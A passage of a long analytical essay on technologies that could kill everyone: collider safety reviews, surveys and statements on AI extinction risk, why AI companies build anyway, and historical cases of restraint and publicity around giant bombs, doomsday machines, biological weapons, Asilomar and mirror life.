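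Physicists who build particle colliders have had to consider whether their machines could cause a catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole, produce a lump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched, or make empty space collapse into a different state. The laboratory commissioned a review. Its main argument was that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

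This argument has two gaps. The first is that anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon moves so fast that it might pass straight through, while something made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. When CERN reviewed its own, larger machine in 2008, physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop nearly anything and have also survived. The second is that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. They used the Earth's rather late formation to calculate that natural disasters of this kind destroy a planet less than once in a billion years.

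Both colliders ran for years without incident. The laboratories commissioned the reviews themselves, which is not ideal, but they published them, so anyone could check the argument for errors, and several people did. At Los Alamos, nobody outside the laboratory could have checked the argument.

### What AI researchers and their bosses say

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to follow Compton's supposed example by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He said it wasn't enough to "feel good about it". Freethought Blogs quotes him as hoping that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

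Bethe could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because he knew what would have to happen for the air to burn and could compare the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence, so for now estimates of its risk are opinions.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked different groups three versions of a question about catastrophe.

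| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Chance that this happens within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers are also three years old, a long time in this field. Even so, the typical researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from the technology their field was developing at about one in twenty, more than 10,000 times Compton's alleged limit.

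The people who run the companies have said similar things, except for LeCun, who now has a company too. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and ten months later he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems, launched his own AI company that summer, and has since put the chance of annihilation at around 20%. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Demis Hassabis won't give a number but calls the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

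AI development is much closer than Trinity to a case of people going ahead while believing the danger is real. Bethe thought there was no chance that the Trinity test would cause a catastrophe, while Amodei puts the chance of one from AI at one in four.

### Why they build it anyway

AI companies' reasons for going ahead sound a lot like Oppenheimer's. They say that somebody will build powerful AI, so careful people should be among the first. They say the world should meet the technology gradually and learn to deal with it. They also expect enormous benefits, which is the reasoned gamble again. They add that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without having some to study.

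Anthropic relies most on the first reason. Whether it is a good reason depends on whether the careful company replaces a careless one or joins it. Suppose a careless project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk is halved. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, which is higher than if the careless project had gone ahead alone. To break even, the careful company would have to influence the careless project enough to cut that project's own risk to about 5%.

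So far, people worried about AI seem mostly to have joined the race to build it. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Amodei and others left OpenAI, worried about safety among other things, and started Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and started xAI. Worry about who would build AI has led to three more companies building it, alongside Google. But Anthropic has also influenced its competitors for the better. In 2023 it published a policy on what safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within a year. No one knows whether that influence was worth adding another competitor.

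The argument about needing models to study is partly right, because it's hard to find out how a system misbehaves before it exists. That is a reason to build a system and test it, but it doesn't explain why the company should then sell it to everybody, except that the company has to fund the next one.

Rotblat's story suggests another way to test a reason, which is to see what people do when it stops applying. Once there was no need to build the bomb before Hitler did, nearly everyone at Los Alamos found another reason to stay. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would like to slow down if their rivals did, and in 2026 company heads publicly backed calls for a slower pace. They may well be sincere, but the physicists who said they were there because of Hitler presumably were too, so sincerity is not enough to show that they would slow down.

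### Whether they believe their own numbers

A popular answer is that builders can't have believed the danger was real. Nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, the argument goes, so a builder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and carries on must be making it up, perhaps to attract investors by making the product sound powerful.

But a passenger can stay off a plane, while Amodei would face the risk from AI whether or not Anthropic existed. We can infer from his work there that he thinks Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely, or at worst not much more likely, or that he wants the benefits AI might bring. We can infer very little about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because he could do the same job whether he put the risk at 1% or 50%.

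The people who run AI companies are also self-selected, since those who think building AI is both very dangerous and wrong don't end up running one. They will tend to have lower estimates of the danger than equally well-informed critics, more faith in themselves, or a stronger wish to see AI built. Musk admitted to this last motive when he launched a new model in July 2025. He said he thought AI would probably turn out well, but even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

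These numbers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI in general. Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI in general gave 5%. An earlier round in 2022 showed the same inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman would probably have said that the narrower question gives people a story to imagine. Whatever the cause, if a few extra words can double the answer, most of these researchers don't have a settled figure in mind. They believe something like "this could go terribly wrong, though it probably won't", and come up with a number when asked.

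That is still a belief, and some people have risked a lot of money to act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, although OpenAI later backed down and let him keep them. It's hard to see why he would do that if he didn't believe his own estimate. His colleagues who stayed may have thought the risk was lower, or that they could do more about it from inside the company. Or they may have been curious, like the physicists who wanted to see whether the calculations would come true.

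## Dangerous technologies that were held back

The physicists at Los Alamos went ahead once they thought they had ruled out the worst danger, and AI developers are going ahead without ruling it out. But looking only at projects like these could make people seem more reckless than they are, because others may have decided against building something just as dangerous. Those decisions are harder to find than projects that went ahead, because an idea that a committee turned down may be recorded only in one paragraph of secret minutes.

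A technology counts as held back only if it meets three conditions. First, it was feasible, or the people deciding at least had good reason to think so, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Second, somebody had a reason to want it. Third, danger was one of the reasons for stopping, because a government that abandons a weapon only to save money may return to it when the price falls.

### How many cases there are

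Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, refused or abandoned, and says that many of them need much more analysis. Some of the examples in his essay for Verfassungsblog have nothing to do with danger. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other examples are more relevant, such as the radioactive "death dust" that America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned.

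The obvious objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were expensive or useless. Maas himself says that costs as well as risks ended the nuclear-powered airplane. He attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to American drivers who found gasoline engines more masculine, but the limited batteries of the time explain it at least as well. Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries. When a state gave up its nuclear weapons program, other countries still had nuclear weapons, and one of them may have been an ally with a large arsenal.

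Maas replies that hindsight misleads people here too. When a state turns down a powerful technology, people later tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. He finds a few cases where officials were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion. That is plausible, but until someone reads the documents to find out which cases these are, the 160 should be counted as leads rather than successes.

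Bans are easier to study because governments usually announce them. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. Most countries condemned or banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and he thinks those bans have held simply because few people want it. Bans on recreational drugs, which many people want and can make cheaply, have done much worse. Sandberg adds that "none of the bans have been watertight". Violations did little harm under Canada's decades-long ban on margarine, which was largely meant to please the dairy industry, but a single violation of a ban on a technology that could destroy humanity might kill everyone.

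The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases where the temptation to pursue a technology was strong. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated. The first is geoengineering, which might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage from global warming each year at about a thousandth of the cost of that damage. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, though the experiments might have helped to show whether it is. The second is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the "human challenge trial", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have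 brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several had been approved.

Korzekwa thinks social norms and uneven blame explain much of this. The public punishes regulators who approve something that goes wrong, but hardly notices when they refuse something that would have gone well.

His main doubt is about the second test, because a technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world but very little to anyone able to build it. Many people would have lived if vaccines had arrived two months earlier, but Pfizer might not have earned much more. So it is unclear how tempted anyone was. AI Impacts also lists plausible cases it has not investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer. Companies certainly wanted those, but they had been selling them for decades and could develop substitutes.

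These cases show that a society can hold back something useful for half a century without a world government. They also suggest that doing so can be a mistake, since Korzekwa thinks public support for America's nuclear safety rules is badly misguided. But no single power plant or vaccine trial could have ended humanity, so people would have survived a few failures by regulators.

### Teller's bigger bomb

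During the Second World War, Edward Teller is said to have kept a list of imaginary weapons on his blackboard at Los Alamos. Wellerstein's *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012) repeats the recollection of one of Teller's colleagues that the delivery method listed for the last and largest weapon was "Backyard". It would not have needed to be carried to a target, because it would probably have killed everyone on Earth wherever it exploded.

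In July 1954, a few months after the Castle Bravo test, Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb to the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One adviser was shocked and said it would contaminate the Earth. The advisers' chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, called the proposal an "advertising stunt".

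Despite this reaction, Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, found that Teller's laboratory at Livermore went on working for several years on a related 1,000-megaton device. It planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. In 1958 the Air Force asked for a study of bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using one might be "feasible but not desirable", because the radioactivity might not stay within the enemy's borders and testing one might be impractical. The following April, the Air Force put off taking a position.

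So danger was among the reasons for hesitating, but the idea soon came back. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, which the American government denounced as a political stunt. Days earlier, when the Soviets were already testing other large bombs, scientists at Livermore had suggested that the military reconsider weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Early in 1962, a scientist at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, remarked dryly that some people now thought there must be a good use for such bombs "that has escaped our attention".

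Some people wanted a very large bomb, even if nobody had a target for it. General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb. In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, approved a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. Later that year he told Congress that America had "no great interest" in such weapons, because by then he was defending a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Bombs of this size are too powerful to test underground, so America could not have both the treaty and the bombs.

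Wellerstein concludes that the superpowers gave up giant bombs because they were hard to carry and several smaller bombs do more damage than one large one, not out of horror at their power. The American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, twice the yield of Teller's bomb, spread over many weapons. The case passes the first test fairly well but only half passes the other two.

Danger mattered more to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge of the giant Soviet bomb. He designed it for 100 megatons but had it tested at half that because he was worried about the fallout. In 1958 he had calculated that even relatively clean bombs would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over the next 8,000 years. By that figure, the test he went ahead with would kill about 330,000 people. He hoped setting such a record would make it the last test of its kind, but the Soviet Union kept testing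 large bombs for another year.

### Weapons meant to kill everyone

In February 1950, four scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on American radio. In the transcript, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the physicist Leo Szilard said that such bombs could be designed to poison the whole Earth with fallout. People later called this design the cobalt bomb. "Who would want to kill everybody on earth?" Szilard asked. He answered that a country losing a war might threaten to do it unless the enemy stopped advancing. The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone rather than accept defeat. Szilard didn't know, but he doubted that the other side would risk finding out.

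A government that doesn't want extinction could therefore still want a weapon capable of causing it, so the second test is easier to pass than it looks. The government might even build such a weapon to survive, if it expects the threat alone to be enough to deter an attack.

It was less certain whether a cobalt bomb could kill everyone. James Arnold of the University of Chicago checked the idea and thought that a bomb that came close would take five or ten years to build and cost between $4 billion and $40 billion. According to *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, a newspaper story whose title overstated his findings, Arnold doubted that the bomb would kill everyone and saw no "immediate danger" that anyone would make one. Time later reported similar doubts from W. H. Clark, who thought some people could survive in deep caves or shelters.

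The Harvard Crimson (1950) was appalled that The New York Times had covered the dispute in its science column, as though the death of the human race were a matter of costs and mechanics. In the broadcast, Szilard had guessed that an arms race in hydrogen bombs would cost America $40 billion a year for air defenses and moving people out of the cities. On these figures, the means to kill nearly everyone would have cost no more than one year of those measures, so cost was no great obstacle.

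No government is known to have built a cobalt bomb. In *Would Russia’s undersea “doomsday drone” carry a cobalt bomb?*, Geist (2016) finds that such a bomb would kill less effectively than ordinary thermonuclear weapons. It might be better at making land uninhabitable, but an attacker would have great difficulty predicting which land. He concludes that Russia is probably not pursuing one. Military leaders prefer weapons with predictable effects, which may have helped keep the cobalt bomb from being built.

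The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took Szilard's threat to its logical conclusion. *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine's abridgment of part of a book he published in 1960, describes a computer that watches for nuclear explosions over the United States and, if it detects, say, five of them, sets off a device that destroys all human life. No sane enemy would attack a country that had one. According to a Hudson Institute paper, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The Doomsday Machine meets the first three criteria very well and is fairly cheap at the $10 billion he supposed it would cost. But it can't be controlled, and a single programming error might end the world.

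Kahn had been nervous about discussing a doomsday machine in case "some colonel" drew up an official requirement for one. To his surprise, everyone rejected the idea. He thought most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, than buy such a machine. This is probably the best Cold War evidence for LeCun's view, because officials saw that the device would kill them all and rejected it. They gave up little by doing so, though, since they already had bombers and missiles to deter an attack.

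Kahn also described a less extreme device, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee only that each side destroyed the other. He noted that practical men found it more acceptable because they would rather be killed by the enemy's weapons than by their own, and he thought this acceptability made it dangerous.

The Soviet Union later built something similar. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 report in Wired, describes it as passing authority to one man in a hidden bunker. *the dead hand* (2009), a post on the writer P. D. Smith's website, discusses interviews with former Soviet officials that suggest the system may not have needed even him, though some of the officials doubted that it was ever fully deployed. Two men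 interviewed by Wired, in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the system was there to restrain Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch in a panic if they knew that retaliation was certain.

Perimeter would have fired ordinary missiles at an enemy, so it isn't the machine that everyone had rejected, though this may not make much difference to the number of dead. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argues in *Omnicide* that America and Russia "each have an actual Doomsday Machine". He means the whole apparatus of missiles, warning systems, crews and plans, which a false alarm could set off.

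In 1961 American military chiefs expected their war plan to kill about 600 million people. In 1982 Teller assured Ellsberg that thermonuclear weapons could not kill more than a quarter of humanity. A year later, scientists published the first papers on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. Ellsberg came to think the 1961 plan would have starved nearly all of the three billion people then alive. His estimate is pessimistic, since researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up. He did not expect a war to kill everyone.

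But he is surely right that nobody set out to acquire a doomsday machine. Governments rejected the single device, then bought missiles one at a time, each for an ordinary military reason, and ended up with something closer to a doomsday machine than they realized. People may be very good at refusing a machine whose stated purpose is to kill everyone, but much worse at noticing when things they built for other purposes could together do the same.

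### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended America's program to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States had worked on these weapons for about 25 years and had good reason to think they would work. Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His advisers also reasoned that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons gained little from germs, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to kill cheaply on the same scale.

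The decision clearly passes the test of feasibility, and danger was at least one of the reasons for it. It also passes the second test. A skeptic could object that the Americans were only giving up something they didn't need, but the Soviet Union, which had broadly similar knowledge, wanted these weapons very much. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to set up a huge new program that would use genetic engineering.

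In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program under cover of the treaty, perhaps partly because its leaders didn't believe the Americans had stopped theirs. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it, and the Soviet documents are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who defected or talked later.

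The Soviets almost certainly knew of the danger to themselves. Zilinskas writes that in 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of their main biological weapons institute, caught plague while working on a vaccine. He traveled to Moscow before he had symptoms and infected two other people, and all three died. The government decided that the institute threatened Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometers away. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and the work continued for more than a decade.

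The Soviets' wish to survive influenced where they did this work but didn't lead them to stop. They may have thought they could control their weapons. That is understandable for anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, but less so for plague, which does.

The case also shows that lists of successful restraint can be wrong. By the late 1970s, both superpowers had renounced biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them, but one was building the largest biological weapons program in history. A historian writing about technological restraint at the time might well have put biological weapons at the top of the list. Outsiders cannot tell restraint from successful cheating, and a secret program can last for decades before anyone corrects the list.

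### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes stopped risky research without a government telling them to. In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another biologist, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of genetic engineering until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, the scientists who saw the letter complied.

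The following February, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and not to do a few experiments at all. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

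Asilomar passes all three tests more convincingly than any of the weapons do. The scientists had the technique in their laboratories and were so eager to use it that some resented every month of delay. They held back only because of the possible danger, which they had recognized before any accident happened.

The scientists gave up fairly little, however. The pause lasted about seven months, and they ended it themselves. The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the rules over the following years. So nobody found out what the scientists would have done if the danger had turned out to be real and they had needed to give up the work for good. The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. By then, according to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union had already decided to use genetic engineering to make germs more useful to its army.

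### Mirror life

In a more recent case, biologists would have to make a more lasting sacrifice. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from amino acids of one form and its DNA from sugars of one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists wanted to. It would have been a major scientific feat, and because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, the cells might have been a cheap source of long-lasting drugs. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among those working towards a mirror cell.

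Adamala and others became alarmed when they discussed the idea with specialists in immunity and ecology, and she gave up her project. The immune system recognizes microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and kill a large share of the planet's people, animals and plants.

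In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in the journal Science, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that doing so was safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work. They thought the technology was at least ten years away.

Publishing the warning was risky, because a malicious reader could learn from it that the idea was worth pursuing. But the possibility of mirror cells had been in print for years, and well-meaning laboratories were openly taking steps towards them. Those laboratories could not have known to stop if the critics had kept quiet. The risk was also lower because nobody could yet build a mirror cell, which left time to persuade people before there was anything to steal.

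The response so far has been encouraging. In February 2025, many people at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar joined the call not to create mirror life. Scientists held further conferences that year in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes large mirror-image molecules, has argued against stopping that work, which has medical uses and is still far from producing a living cell. Researchers will resent a rule that is too broad, but one that is too narrow may let different laboratories each take a harmless step until the final step to mirror life is easy.

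Mirror life passes the second and third tests very well. People who wanted the technology, and had money and reputations invested in it, dropped it because they had imagined what it might do. This is about the best evidence possible that imagining a disaster can help prevent it. But mirror life doesn't yet pass the first test, because giving up something that is ten years away is easier than giving up something that works. By Sandberg's criteria, a ban should hold best now, while the work needs rare skills and only a few groups are close. But it will have to hold for much longer, as the techniques get cheaper.

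### The failures nobody could record

People have thought of several ways to kill everyone, and humanity's survival so far offers little reassurance, because if people had failed even once, nobody would be alive to record it. The collider physicists had to deal with the same problem.

Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets each face five inventions that would kill everyone on the planet. The chance that someone builds any given invention is 2% on the 1,000 careful planets and 50% on the 1,000 reckless ones. About 904 careful planets survive all five (0.98^5 is 90.4%), as do about 31 reckless ones (0.5^5 is 3.1%). Historians on all 935 surviving planets find records of five lethal inventions, none of which was built. They would all calculate a 100% success rate at holding back such inventions, although the real rate on 31 of the planets was 50%.

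Philosophers disagree about how much this should reassure survivors. Some argue that a survivor probably lives on a careful planet, because 97% of surviving planets are careful. Others answer that people could never have observed their own extinction, so their survival is no evidence that they were careful and leaves the odds unchanged.

Even on the first view, the record is consistent with a worrying amount of recklessness. A planet with a 10% chance of building each invention would have a 59% chance of building none of the five. Humanity's list is also very short. Teller's bomb might not have killed everyone, nor might a cobalt bomb, and nobody can make mirror life yet. People have refused a few weapons that were probably not lethal enough, and not much use, which is little evidence of what they would do with an invention that was both deadly and valuable.

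There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas points out that technologies nobody built are easy to forget, so ordinary restraint is probably more common than it seems. But most of the forgotten cases will be technologies like hovertrains, which could not have destroyed humanity, so finding more of them would teach us little about whether people would hold back one that could.

Dangers that would leave survivors provide better evidence, because historians can count the failures as well as the successes. The record on these dangers is mixed. The United States gave up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built more. Geneticists voluntarily paused their work for a few months, while Soviet officials responded to an outbreak of plague by moving the laboratory. People may take much more care when a technology could kill everyone, as the officials who rejected Kahn's machine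 seem to have done. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, and the superpowers stockpiled hydrogen bombs for more than twenty years before anyone published a paper on nuclear winter.

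## Does publicity for a dangerous idea lead people to pursue it?

The biologists who warned against mirror life risked prompting some reader to pursue it. A few well-known stories from the history of weapons seem to show this happening, but in most of them publicity mattered less than the story implies, because the reader already knew of the idea or had other reasons to pursue it.

### Szilard, Wells and a published measurement

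In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which scientists learn to release the energy of atoms in 1933 and aircraft later destroy the world's great cities with "atomic bombs". Wells got the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had for years been telling the public about the energy in radium. Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. He later recalled that it impressed him but didn't make him wonder whether such things could really happen.

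In September 1933 The Times reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Szilard disliked hearing experts say that something couldn't be done, and the report started him thinking. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The clearest effect of Wells's novel was to make Szilard more careful. When he applied for a patent in 1934, he wanted to keep it secret, and he said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. The British War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty agreed to it in 1936.

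Szilard could keep his own idea secret, but he couldn't keep other scientists from publishing theirs. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered, independently of him and Wells, that uranium atoms can split. Within weeks physicists in several countries were wondering about a chain reaction. In February 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, not to publish on the subject. Joliot's team went ahead, partly because related American work was already in print, and on April 22 published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later the German chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to their country's war office about an explosive far more powerful than any in use. British scientists alerted their own government at about the same time.

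The French paper is better evidence than the novel that publicity can lead to a weapon. Its readers had the training and motive to pursue one, and some of them acted within days. But they were responding to a sign that a weapon might work, and didn't need a description of the destruction it could cause. Joliot might not have delayed them for long by withholding the paper, since Szilard and others in New York had made a similar measurement in March.

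That summer, Szilard helped draft Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. After five years of trying to keep a dangerous idea quiet, he took it to a government because he was afraid that Germany already had it.

### Flyorov and the silent journals

In 1940, American physicists began keeping their work on uranium out of the journals, as Szilard had wanted. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had just helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant at Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

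Flyorov's inference was clever and correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked. If ten leading physicists each have an even chance of publishing something in a given year, independently of one another, all ten will publish nothing only about once in a thousand years. But the physicists' silences weren't independent, because many American nuclear physicists had left to work on radar during the war. Fewer papers would have appeared even without a bomb project.

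It isn't clear that Stalin ever read the letter. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so his government had better evidence than the absence of published research. It restarted uranium research in September 1942 and kept the project small for the rest of the war. The largest piece of publicity came in August 1945, when America destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible.

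The silence revealed some information, but probably didn't change much. It may also have done some good, since the Germans didn't get the measurements that the Americans withheld. Secrecy works best when it starts before outsiders expect to hear from the scientists, because people notice when scientists who have published for years suddenly stop.

### A treaty and a bluff

In 1925, governments in Geneva agreed to ban the use of poison gas in war, and at Poland's suggestion they extended the ban to germ weapons. The Japanese army doctor Ishii Shiro is said to have read a report on this agreement and reasoned that nobody would ban a weapon that didn't work. After a tour of foreign laboratories, he pressed the army to develop biological weapons. He later led Unit 731, which killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and spread disease in Chinese cities.

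If the story is true, the ban drew Ishii's attention to biological weapons. But he was already a trained bacteriologist looking for a way to rise in the army, and the general idea was no secret, since German agents had infected horses and mules during the First World War. The treaty seems to have given him an argument to use with his superiors, who were more willing than most to fund such work. Dozens of other governments read the same treaty, and most didn't respond by starting a program. The story also comes largely from later accounts of what Ishii thought, and he may have cited foreign interest to win funding, whether or not it was his reason for taking up the subject.

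The Soviet Union expanded its work on biological weapons at about the time President Nixon gave them up. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, thinks American disinformation may have helped to spur this expansion. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he writes that American intelligence used double agents to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its own program.

Such a deception could have had this effect without teaching the Soviets any biology, because it only had to make them suspect that the Americans were cheating. A report from a trusted spy is also more persuasive than one in a newspaper. But the Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since the 1920s, and some of its leading scientists were urging it to apply the new genetics to them. Its leaders might have doubted Nixon's word anyway, so the disinformation could have settled the matter or merely confirmed what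 they already believed.

### Al-Qaeda's "Yogurt"

Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw al-Qaeda's nuclear and biological efforts (Harmouch, 2025). On April 15, 1999, Zawahiri wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book on biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. An American journalist later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

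In a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

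This case comes closer than any of the older ones to showing that a warning led someone to pursue a weapon. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent the story, and al-Qaeda started its program the following month.

There are still reasons to doubt that the warnings were decisive. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, dates al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he is right, publicity still played a part, but it was publicity for a real attack. Bin Laden's 1998 declaration about religious duty also came before Zawahiri's message, and al-Qaeda's formal structure from the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons. Western warnings may therefore have drawn a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards a particular kind.

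The program, code-named "Yogurt", had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda at least a hundred times as much, $400,000 to $500,000 by the official American inquiry's estimate. The microbiologist Zawahiri recruited complained about money and couldn't get the materials he needed, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when American forces arrived in Afghanistan in October 2001. He tried to start again in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and the program never produced a usable weapon.

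Zawahiri had believed the warning's claim that such weapons were easy to make, which turned out to be wrong. Al-Qaeda wasted only a little time as a result, and the next group to hear such a warning might have better scientists.

The years after September 11 were a much larger test of publicity. The American government talked constantly about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and went to war in Iraq partly because of that threat. Vice President Dick Cheney traveled with a biohazard suit. Bergen's history in CTC Sentinel recounts that al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine, but according to the CIA officer who hunted the bombers, the deaths came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. The Islamic State later ruled more people than live in New York City and drew 40,000 recruits from abroad, yet its chemical weapons were weaker than those of the First World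 War.

These groups had heard of the idea, and some of them tried it, but they lacked skill. If AI supplies that skill, as Bergen fears, the same amount of publicity could do much more harm.

### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

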